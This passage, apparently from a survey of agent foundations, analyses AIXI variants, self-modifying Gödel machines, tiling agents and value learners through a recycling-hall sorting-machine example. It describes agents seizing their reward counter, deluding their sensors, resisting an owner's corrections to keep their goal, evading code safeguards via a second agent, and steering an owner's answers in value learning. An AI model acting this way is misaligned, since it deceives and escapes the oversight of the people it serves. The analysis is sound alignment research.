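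The underlying difficulty is that joint AIXI is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses. A Bayesian learner's predictions are guaranteed to converge on the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers, a condition called a grain of truth. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way to meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

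*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this device to build a reflective universal inductor, a predictor for agents that consider themselves part of the world. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings, and the correct universe can be among them. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so what it learns about either itself or the world can improve its predictions about the other.

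The main application is to groups of agents. In one standard example, two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that recognises its copy can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The paper's stated contributions concern this kind of prediction and cooperation. They give the agent a richer account of who is acting, but no new account of what its reward stands for.

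Wyeth applies a similar predictor to corrupted actions in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. The agent chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. After some experience in the radioactive room, the robot would expect to act erratically there, so it would value the room at 0.2 a step and stay outside. The agent can be this cautious even when nothing is corrupting its actions. In an example Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent could easily swim to a better island but stays put because it isn't sure it will choose to swim once it is in the water. He hoped to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would behave almost optimally, but he now marks that theorem as broken.

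Joint AIXI and self-reflective AIXI both treat reward as a number inside the percept, as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter's paper doesn't discuss what the number refers to. Self-reflective AIXI adds up expected future rewards as its predecessors do.

### Representing a redefined reward

"The reward channel has been redefined" can mean several things. If someone connects the reward wire to another register, even plain AIXI can represent the change, as it can any other change to its input.

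A change inside the planner is a harder case. Suppose a software update makes the sorting machine's planner add up a new variable, which is always 1, instead of $r_k$. The old wire still delivers $r_k$, but the planner now gives every action the same value, so the machine stops sorting reliably and the counter falls to nearly 0.

Before the update, plain AIXI could represent the new variable as a fact about a computer in the hall. But its formula assumes that it will still choose later actions by $r_k$, so it would expect to keep earning 0.6 a step and would not give up even one step of sorting to stop the update. An agent that predicts its own actions could do better. If it had watched the same update ruin another machine, it could give weight to a universe in which its own actions become erratic and $r_k$ collapses. It would then represent the redefinition as a change in its own behavior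 and count it as a loss of reward.

In a third kind of redefinition, the owner decides that the counter should now measure only clean glass but has not yet changed the wiring or the code. A self-predicting agent could represent her decision too, but only through its effect on later actions and percepts, such as her complaints about dirty bottles or the arrival of a new sensor. As with AIXI's programs, two universes that produce exactly the same actions and percepts give the same total reward, whatever the number stands for in each.

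## When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

An agent that predicts its own actions can count a harmful software update as a loss of future reward, which gives it a reason to stop the update. It can judge changes it makes to itself in the same way. If the sorting machine could edit its code, it could give itself an easier goal, such as one that counts every step as a complete success. Whether it would do this depends on whether it judges the edit by its current goal or by the new one.

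### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One is that almost all systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they assign values to outcomes. An agent uses its present goal to choose all its actions, including whether to change that goal. A later version with a different goal would probably do less for the present one, so the agent rates the change poorly.

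*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's presentation of the paper, describes an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it values now. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by putting barriers around the system's code or giving it a revulsion against changing itself. The system would look for a way around either safeguard, perhaps by building a second agent to do the forbidden computation. He would rather design systems whose self-improvements are safe.

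He also expects such systems to write their goals out explicitly. Designers may at first leave a goal implicit in an algorithm, but a system that expects later versions of itself to make further changes needs a clear statement of what those changes should serve. The sorting machine could write down either "maximise $r_k$" or "maximise correctly sorted items", since both would describe its past behaviour, and its drive to preserve goals would then lead it to protect whichever one it had written.

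Omohundro lists three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored in the machine. An agent might value the time during which its stored utility function is zero, in which case it should overwrite the function. If the function took up a lot of storage, an agent might delete parts it never expected to use. An agent might also add a desire for retribution to its goal and show this to its rivals so that they would believe its threats. He credits this last case to Carl Shulman and considers it the most interesting.

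Omohundro says that whether an agent wireheads depends on how its designers formulate the goal. A chess robot, for example, will have an internal register that records the number of games it has won. If its utility function is to make that number as large as possible, a subprogram can increase it without playing chess. He says the problem doesn't arise if the function refers to what the designers want to happen in the world.

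The paper's abstract also predicts that almost all systems will protect the mechanisms that measure their utility from corruption. This follows for a robot that values winning games, because a false register would mislead it about how many it had won. But a robot that values the number in the register wouldn't regard increasing it as corruption, since a higher number is more of what it values. Designers therefore can't infer from a robot's drive to preserve its goal which of the two they have built.

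### Actions that change the agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised Omohundro's argument and found conditions under which it fails. They gave each action two parts. The first part, $\check a_t$, acts on the world, for example by moving the sorting machine's arm. The second part changes the agent, and they modelled this in two ways:

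- In policy modification, $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$. The agent chooses the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will select its next action.
- In utility modification, $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$. The agent chooses the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that it will have at the next step, and its next policy is whichever one is best by that function.

An agent that wants to stay as it is chooses its present policy or utility function again. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's abilities by letting it make essentially any change to itself at any step. If an agent with that much freedom declines to damage its goal, one with fewer options should too.

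One example is a chess program that sends its moves as text and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The designer wanted the program to apply its intelligence to chess, but it can now get maximum utility without making another good move, as long as nobody changes the function back.

The model assumes modification independence, which means that the agent's utilities and the probabilities it gives to future percepts depend on what it does in the world and not on its edits to itself. If two versions of the sorting machine move the arm identically, their expected rewards are the same, even if their code differs. The assumption excludes situations where people inspect the code and react to it.

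### Three ways to value the future

The chess program's choice depends on how it calculates the value of a future in which it has changed. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. Let $h_k$ be the history of world actions and percepts up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, say how much the agent discounts each further step. The values of an action at step $t$ are

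$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{installed}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with $u_{k+1}$, the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step with $u_t$, the function they have now. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, whatever edits it makes, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}$ is the expectation under that assumption. The realistic agent uses $\mathbb{E}_{\text{installed}}$, the expectation when each later action is chosen by whichever policy the agent has installed by then.

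Suppose the sorting machine has 100 steps left, does not discount the future, and currently values correctly sorted items at 0.1 each, up to 1 a step. It expects to score 0.6 a step, or 60 in total. It can install a new goal without penalty, and this goal scores every step as 1 whatever happens. A machine with the new goal would have no reason to sort anything, so suppose it would stop.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of installing the new goal | Choice |
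|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 0 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent values the change at 100 units because its later self will count 100. The ignorant agent uses its present goal but wrongly assumes that it will keep sorting after the change. The realistic agent foresees that the arm will stop, and an idle arm is worth nothing under its present goal. Even if the new goal left the machine choosing at random, and it happened to sort a few items worth 6 in total, the realistic agent would refuse the change, since 6 is less than the 60 it expects from refusing.

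### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. The hedonistic agent's utility cannot exceed 1 at any step, so its discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that installs the constant function 1 at every step reaches this limit, so no other policy can beat it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 100, the same as for the sorting machine's 100 undiscounted steps.

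The ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one point. Its calculation assumes that its present policy will keep acting in either case, and modification independence ensures that the edit itself doesn't change the percepts or the utilities. The agent might therefore leave its code alone forever or wreck it on the next step, because nothing in its calculation favours either.

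The third theorem assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at step $t$ is still optimal by the original utility function, and consider a successor that would act worse after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so installing that successor would lower the expected total utility. Making the same movement in the world while keeping the original policy would be better. An optimal policy therefore never installs the worse successor, so the policy at step $t+1$ is optimal too.

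Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. That is weaker than it sounds, because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that do modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties at random. A change is harmless in this sense if the new policy acts as well as the old one in every situation the agent will actually reach, though it may prescribe terrible actions in situations that never come up.

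The paper calls it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well on its original goal, since its value function measures exactly that. The result is useful mainly because it shows designers which details to get right. To keep its goal, an agent must both predict what its successor will do and judge the result by its present goal, a principle that designers of reward learners later developed as current-reward-function optimisation. A hedonistic agent will still install the constant function even if it accurately predicts its later behaviour.

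Plain AIXI is closest to the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents built on the assumption that they can never affect themselves are typically ignorant. AIXI's formula makes that assumption, so AIXI has no reason to stop a software update that would ruin its planner.

Goal preservation also has drawbacks for the owner. A realistic agent would resist her corrections, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that refused to let its programmers delete one of its three goals. Everitt and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with two related ones. If designers planned to refine a realistic agent's utility function as it learned, the agent would want to stop the refinement. An agent designed to explore might also remove its exploration, because exploring usually lowers the reward it expects.

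### Keeping the goal and taking the counter

The realistic machine refused the new goal because it valued sorted items. Suppose its current goal is instead the sum of $r_k$, as in AIXI. If it installed the constant goal, the arm would stop, the counter would read 0, and the sum of $r_k$ would be 0. The machine would again refuse, because the change would score poorly under its current goal.

Suppose the machine also considers taking over the counter. The attempt takes 10 steps and is certain to succeed, after which the machine receives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 90 steps. Under its present goal this is worth 90, compared with 60 for honest sorting, so the realistic machine keeps its goal and takes the counter. If the attempt might fail, the earlier thresholds apply, and the machine's ability to edit itself doesn't change them.

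A hedonistic machine in the same position might leave the counter alone, since it can install the constant goal and credit itself with 100 straight away. An ignorant machine would take the counter and be indifferent to its goal. So the agent that best preserves its goal is no safer around the counter than the ignorant one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result doesn't stop the chess program from changing the chessboard software to report wins, because that alters the percept and not the utility function. They use the word "wireheading" only for this kind of interference and don't count it as self-modification.

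Once the realistic machine has secured the counter, the theorem permits it to abandon its goal in some cases. If the wire will stay at 1 for the rest of the machine's life whatever it does, a successor with no goal would collect just as much $r_k$, so the machine would be indifferent about becoming that successor. If there were any chance that a technician would repair the wire, however, the machine would keep its goal, because only a successor that still valued $r_k$ would defend the wire.

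Whether a goal is stable is therefore independent of whether it has the right referent. A realistic machine that values $r_k$ has a stable goal, but the wrong referent from the start. An ignorant machine that values sorted items has the right referent but might lose it at any step through a careless edit. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function $u_1$, and they acknowledge that this assumes $u_1$ captures what people want. Under their theorem, the agent keeps $u_1$, including any mistake in the original function.

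### When others can read or alter the agent

Modification independence excludes Omohundro's example of a credible threat. Suppose a neighbouring machine steals bottles from the belt, which cuts the value of what the sorting machine sorts from 0.6 to 0.5 a step. If the sorting machine adds revenge to its goal and lets the neighbour read its code, the neighbour stops stealing. Over 100 steps, the sorting machine then sorts items worth 60 by its original goal instead of 50, provided it never has to carry out the threat. A realistic agent would make this change. The theorem doesn't apply because the edit changes the neighbour's behaviour and therefore the sorting machine's percepts.

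The environment may also write to the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider this case in the second half of their 2011 paper on the delusion box and call the resulting vulnerability mortality. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. Once the box delivers the maximum reward, only a change to the program that operates the box can reduce the agent's reward. The agent therefore preserves its goal along with its code, but does nothing for its owner.

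Changes to the agent's memory are harder to guard against. The realistic agent's theorem takes the history of actions and percepts as given, but a real machine reads its history from a chip. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) treat memory as part of the environment, which can therefore change it. They found it difficult to guarantee that an agent's memories are trustworthy, even if the agent has infinite computing power. The agent can use more computation to check whether its records are consistent with each other, but an intruder who can write to the whole memory can make a false history consistent.

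Suppose the sorting machine has learned over 500 steps that glass goes in the left bin, and a fault then swaps "left" and "right" throughout its records. The machine still values correctly sorted items and still chooses the best action for the history it has, but that history is now false, so it puts the glass in with the plastic. Its goal is unchanged, and so is its policy in the formal sense, since a policy is a rule that takes a history as input.

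Unreliable memory can even change which kind of policy is best. Orseau and Ring show that in some environments, only an agent that acts with true randomness can be optimal. This might happen in a maze with two junctions that look alike, where the agent must turn left at the first and right at the second. If the maze wipes the agent's memory after every step, an agent that follows a fixed rule will turn the same way both times and always fail. An agent that tosses a coin at each junction will get through one time in four.

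These results limit the scope of the realistic agent's theorem but leave its reasoning intact. They show that an agent's commitment to its goal protects the goal only if the agent's stored program and stored past are also safe from others. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), a companion paper from the same year, proposed a measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. The integrity of such an agent's program cannot be treated as a separate assumption, because the agent's own actions can affect whether the program stays intact.

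### The Gödel machine

A self-modifying machine could guard against harmful edits by changing its code only after proving that the change is good. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a machine in theory in *Gödel Machines*. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to their own provability.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world, which could be Hutter's AIXItl, and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of rewards from now to the end of the machine's life at time $T$:

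$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

While the first program acts, the searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove that

$$u(\text{run the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

If the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. A relaxed version of the rule also allows changes that the machine can prove will do no harm.

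Schmidhuber's optimality theorem addresses the worry that the machine would install the first small improvement it finds and miss a larger one. Suppose the sorting machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 a step. Rewrite A would take 10 steps to install and raise its earnings to 0.65 a step, so A is worth 990 × 0.65 = 643.5, compared with 600 for the present code. But suppose the searcher would find rewrite B after 50 steps if left running, and that B would also take 10 steps to install but raise earnings to 0.8. Continuing to search is then worth 30 + 940 × 0.8 = 782, which is more than A. The right-hand side of the condition includes every rewrite that the searcher would find later, so the machine can't validly prove that it should install A unless A would itself lead to something as good as B.

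Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given the utility function, if the axioms are consistent. This also applies to changes in how the machine rewrites itself, because a proof that one rewrite is good must account for all the later rewrites it makes possible.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. The machine must ignore real improvements that can't be proved, and some proofs would take longer to find than the machine's lifetime. One participant in *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion from the early 2010s, doubted that the proof search would ever finish in complicated environments, where the best strategy may be impossible to compute or to prove optimal. He found no convincing answer in Schmidhuber's writings.

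Schmidhuber anticipated the worry about easier goals. Asked whether the machine could install a "bogus" utility function that promises big rewards, he answered that it couldn't, because it would first have to prove that the change was useful according to its present utility function. In the terms used by Everitt and colleagues, the machine values the future realistically, and it also requires proof before it changes itself.

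Schmidhuber specifies the reward in an axiom. In his example, bits 17 and 18 of the machine's memory hold an input, and the total reward goes up by 3 whenever both bits are 1. He assumes that only external inputs can change these bits. This is a version of the address rule for the sorting machine, with the added protection that the machine's software can't write to the address. But if the machine's arm holds the input wire at the right voltage, an external input sets both bits to 1, and the total reward goes up by 3 under the axiom.

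A Gödel machine with suitable axioms about wires could therefore prove that it should rewrite itself to hold the wire forever. Schmidhuber describes a similar case, in which a machine in "certain uninteresting environments" maximises its reward by becoming dumb, for example by repeating one action that activates a pleasure centre as fast as it can. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The recycling hall is such an environment for a machine that can reach its own reward wire. The participant who doubted that the search would end in hard cases gave a lever that maximises the reward as an example of an easy case, where the proof would be short.

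### Whether a machine can trust its next proof checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) raised a different objection to the Gödel machine in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, posted to a mailing list that October. He argued that to replace the part of itself that checks proofs, the machine would have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Otherwise it might hand control to a checker that approves harmful rewrites.

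The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. If a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true", then it can already prove P. This is harmless when P is true and provable. But to rely on its proofs in general, a machine must prove the statement for every P, including "1 = 2". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 1 = 2, and since a contradiction implies everything, it could prove that any rewrite of itself was excellent.

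A consistent machine can't, in general, prove that its own proofs are reliable. For the same reason, it can't prove this about a successor with the same axioms. It may be able to prove it about a successor with weaker axioms, but then, over a long series of rewrites, each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Two other members of the list thought Yudkowsky was asking for too much. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested that the machine need only prove that anything the new checker accepts is either true or something the old checker would have accepted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out that the purpose of a new theorem prover is to find the same proofs faster. The machine would only have to show that the new prover proves exactly what the old one does, which doesn't require either prover to be right.

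Yudkowsky replied that this would need an amendment to Schmidhuber's design, because Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that a change raises expected utility, and doing the same thing faster isn't always an improvement. He imagined a machine whose initial program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. Doubling that program's speed would only double the rate of shocks. To infer that a faster prover is better, the machine must assume that its present prover works, which leads back towards Löb's theorem.

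Yudkowsky then proposed a compromise in which the machine would use a separate test for changes to its proof checker. A new checker would pass if it accepted only proofs that the old one would accept, and all other changes would have to pass the expected utility test. This resembles Wei Dai's suggestion, but it would leave some parts of the machine permanently fixed, including the connection between the checker and the rest. The machine therefore could not rewrite itself completely, as Schmidhuber had claimed it could. Yudkowsky warned that he had not formalised the argument and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw.

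*AI reflection problem* continued the argument over Wei Dai's suggestion seven years later. Some participants thought it was correct. One objected that the machine could use it to copy its theorem prover but not the rule it had used to decide to make the copy, since that rule would depend on assuming its own consistency. Another asked why the machine should be able to rewrite its proof searcher, since a fixed searcher could look for improvements to a separate program that acts in the world and would still find most of the useful ones. He acknowledged that the acting program might then destroy the searcher's hardware, because both would share AIXI's assumption that programs exist outside the world.

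### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) stated the problem more precisely in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent will approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which will approve a third, and so on, like a pattern of identical tiles. They showed that the most straightforward way to define such an agent runs into Löb's theorem, a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle. They also found technical methods that avoid it in their formal setting, though they say these only partly address the underlying puzzle.

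Yudkowsky wants proofs because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite carried an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the goal, a machine that made 1,000 rewrites would have about a 37% chance of keeping its goal. Testing each new version on sample problems would leave some such risk every time, whereas a proof adds no new risk at each step if the axioms are true. He also thinks proof suits the inside of a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, but he says the logic used in the paper is a poor fit for most of the world outside the chip.

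The paper left two larger problems open. Its only extension to agents that reason with probabilities is, according to its abstract, very crude. A theorem stays proved when the agent learns something new, but a probability of 0.99 may fall to 0.5, so an agent can't pass its confidence on to a successor as it would pass on a proof. The paper also lacks a good rule for agents with limited computing power. These agents can't find the best possible successor, and a rule that accepts any successor above some standard is too weak.

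In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied this question for Orseau and Ring's embedded agents. The agents in their paper approve a change only if they can find a suitable proof about it. If such an agent has too much power to reason about itself, its logic becomes inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad changes. If it has too little, it can't approve even obviously good ones.

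One commenter on the 2013 paper guessed that there were perhaps ten billion equally likely designs for advanced AI, so work on a single model would almost certainly be irrelevant to real systems. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model helps even when it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it lacks. His example was AIXI, which had allowed critics to describe the anvil problem and the seizure of the reward channel much more formally than they otherwise could have.

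### What a proof carries through a rewrite

If someone solved all the logical problems, the sorting machine could rewrite itself a thousand times and prove each time that the new version would serve the utility function in its axioms at least as well as the old one. In 2004, Wei Dai pointed out that the axioms themselves might contain mistakes the machine couldn't fix, such as a carelessly defined utility function. He didn't see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI, and he said the Gödel machine had inherited this problem from AIXI. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the whole problem of building a beneficial AI "in a nutshell", but he thought it hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber unless Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine.

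Michael Roy Ames (2004), another member of the list, argued that a machine must check the results of its proofs against reality, as scientists do, even when they follow from its axioms. This would help with some mistakes. Suppose the machine's goal is to sort items into the right bins, and one of its axioms is that every pulse from the sensor means a correctly sorted item. It could prove that it should show the sensor a film of falling bottles, since this would produce the most pulses. If it then looked into the bins and found them empty, it would have evidence that the axiom was false. If it could revise its axioms, it would go back to sorting.

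Ames's check fails if the mistake is in the utility function. Suppose the function refers to the pulses themselves. The machine shows the film, looks into the bins and again finds them empty, but this contradicts none of its axioms, because its goal doesn't involve the bins. The owner can see that something is wrong only because she knows what she meant a pulse to stand for. A proof can ensure that each new version of the machine keeps the formula, but it can't preserve what she meant unless somebody has already put that into the axioms.

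Even a correctly written goal can come to refer to something different while its text stays the same. One commenter on the tiling paper sketched an AI with a fixed goal and a database of beliefs it could change, then noticed that the goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs. Suppose the sorting machine's goal contains the term "bottle". The machine's beliefs determine which objects that term refers to. If it revises them to use a simpler category that includes both bottles and pictures of bottles, it could satisfy the goal by printing pictures, and checking the goal's text would not reveal the change.

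## Goals about the world instead of the reward input

An owner who wants bottles benefits from a machine that keeps its goal only if that goal is about bottles, and AIXI's goal is about a number on its input. Several researchers have therefore proposed replacing reward in the agent's goal with a utility function that assigns values to what happens in the world. Some writers on AI risk assumed this design. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets ordinary reinforcement learners aside because they may hijack their own reward, and instead considers an AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs".

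### The experience machine

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define the two kinds of agent for a simple case in which each takes one action:

$$V^{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r \qquad\qquad V^{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to reaching state $s$ after action $a$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability it assigns to receiving reward $r$ in that state. The reward $r$ does not appear in the utility agent's formula.

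Suppose the sorting machine's utility function gives 0.1 for each item in the right bin, up to 1 a step.

| Action | Items in the right bins | Counter | Value to a reward agent | Value to a utility agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort for one step | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Write 1 to the counter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Show the sensor a photograph of falling bottles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both agents predict that after they write to the counter, it will read 1 and the bottles will still be on the belt, but only the utility agent's value depends on where the bottles are.

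Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. You can enter a machine that will give you the most pleasant delusions possible, but you will be no use to the real world while you are inside. A reward agent would enter, but a utility agent would not. The comparison works because you choose before you are deluded. Someone already inside may be unable to tell that the experiences are false, but someone deciding whether to enter knows that they will be and can count that against entering. The sorting machine likewise evaluates the photograph before putting it up.

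A utility agent whose goal leaves out reward doesn't value the counter in itself, but it might still write to the counter if that lets it sort more bottles. Suppose the owner switches the machine off whenever the counter falls below 0.5, and the machine can sort only three items in a poor batch. If writing 0.5 keeps the machine running for another 100 steps, it can sort about 600 more items.

### Utility over histories

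Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, stayed close to AIXI's formula. His observation-utility agent replaces the sum of rewards with a function $u(h)$ of the whole history $h$ of actions and percepts. The value of an action is then

$$V(a_k) = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a_k)\, u(h).$$

AIXI is the special case in which $u$ adds up the rewards in the history. The owner could instead choose a function that ignores the counter and counts bottles in the camera pictures. But Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had this kind of function, and it used the delusion box. The history also includes the machine's actions, so she could subtract points whenever the arm moves towards the camera or the counter, but she would have to anticipate every way the machine could reach them.

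Since a suitable function is so hard to write by hand, Dewey also defined a value learner, which starts with many candidate functions:

$$V(a_k) = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a_k) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

The designers supply $P(u \mid h)$, which gives the probability of each candidate utility function $u$ given a history $h$. The online discussion *value learners and wireheading* describes the resulting agent as having a mutable value system.

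Suppose one candidate counts all correctly sorted items and the other counts only clean ones. The machine can sort ten items without washing them, six of which are clean, or wash the items first and sort seven clean ones. If it gives the first candidate a probability of 0.7, sorting without washing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and washing is worth 7. The owner then complains about dirty glass, and the probability of the first candidate falls to 0.1. Sorting without washing is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the machine starts washing.

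The rule $P(u \mid h)$ is part of the agent's definition, so no action can replace it, but the machine can influence the evidence it uses. If the rule takes the owner's answers at face value, the machine could wait until she is busy and ask whether dirty glass is really such a problem. A careless "no" would make the easier function more probable. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have an incentive to do this.

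### Utility from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, began with an example about his dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based this judgment on his mental model of the dogs, and he would avoid any delusion that made that model inaccurate. Watching a film on television doesn't make it inaccurate, because he uses the film to update his model of a make-believe world.

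His agent does something similar in two steps. It first selects the program that best explains its history:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The programs may include randomness, so $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observations in $h$ given the agent's actions. The prior weight $\rho(q)$ halves with every extra bit, as in AIXI. A 10-bit program that gave the history a probability of 0.128 would outweigh a 12-bit program that gave it 0.4, because the shorter program has four times the prior weight.

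The agent then calculates utility from the internal states of the winning program, $q_0$:

$$u(h) := \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is one possible history of those internal states, such as the number of items in each bin at every step.

Suppose the machine writes 1 to the counter and sorts nothing. Its model might give a 95% chance that no item reached the right bin and a 5% chance that one rolled in by accident, so the step is worth 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the machine sorts normally and the counter shows 0.7, the model might give a 10% chance that one of the seven items bounced out, so the step is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69. As with Yudkowsky's external reference, the machine learns nothing about the bins from a reading it set itself. Hibbard therefore insists that a model-based utility function must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

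The agent needs a model of its environment before it can use a model-based function. Hibbard therefore starts it with a separate training function that motivates it to learn about the environment, and switches to the model-based function once the model predicts well enough. He gives two simple examples in which the agent doesn't delude itself, but acknowledges that they don't prove the same for a broad class of agents.

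Relying on a single program also has a drawback. If two programs explain the history almost equally well and the bins are empty only in the slightly less probable one, Hibbard's function does not account for that possibility unless the more probable program also allows for it.

### Utility inside the sum over programs

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, kept all the programs. He reasoned that everything that happens depends on the program the world runs on and on the agent's actions, so the utility function should take both as its input. With $e_i$ for the percept in cycle $i$, his rule is

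$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \ldots e_m} u(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum of rewards is gone, and $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ stands inside the sum over programs. ($U$ is still the universal Turing machine.)

This lets the agent care about differences that it can't observe. Suppose two programs of equal length print the same percepts, but one contains a world with ten bottles in the bins, and the other contains a world with the bottles on the floor and a photograph in front of the camera. The two programs contribute equally to AIXI's choice. Mennen's function can give 1 to the first and 0 to the second, so his agent would prefer an action that put the bottles in the bins under both programs.

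Mennen claims that with this rule "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". He writes that the function only has to compute everything that happens in a given program and evaluate how desirable it is.

Mennen found a problem for agents that live forever. Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step $n$ is worth $1 - 1/n$, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing one step later is always worth more, so the agent waits forever and gets 0. Mennen rules this out with a continuity condition, which requires that if a sequence of plans agrees with some plan for longer and longer, their utilities approach that plan's utility. The button example violates this condition because the utilities of longer and longer waits approach 1, while waiting forever is worth 0.

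### Whether an agent can value what it doesn't perceive

In an online debate about AIXI, one participant argued that anyone who limits a utility function to a sensory channel has "already lost". He or she said such a function would either be wrong or contain a hidden second induction system (another procedure for working out what the world is like). A commenter on Dewey's agents took nearly the opposite view, that a utility function should depend on the sensory inputs an agent expects and on its internal state. He disliked the term "observation utility" because it suggested that an agent might maximise the unobserved, which he thought impossible.

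Some algebra shows that both had a point. For a finite lifetime, the programs in Mennen's formula can be grouped by the history they fit. His agent then makes exactly the same choices as an observation-utility agent with the function

$$\bar u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)}{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}},$$

which is the average utility of the programs that remain possible at the end of history $h$. This function takes only actions and percepts as input, so the agent does work from nothing else. But calculating it means weighing every program against the history, and that is the second induction system. Hibbard's $u(h)$ has the same structure, with one program in place of the average.

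An agent's limited perception therefore limits its evidence, but doesn't force it to value the evidence itself, just as Hibbard doesn't have to value the silence from his kitchen. A function that only counts bottles in pictures contains no induction system, so a photograph can satisfy it.

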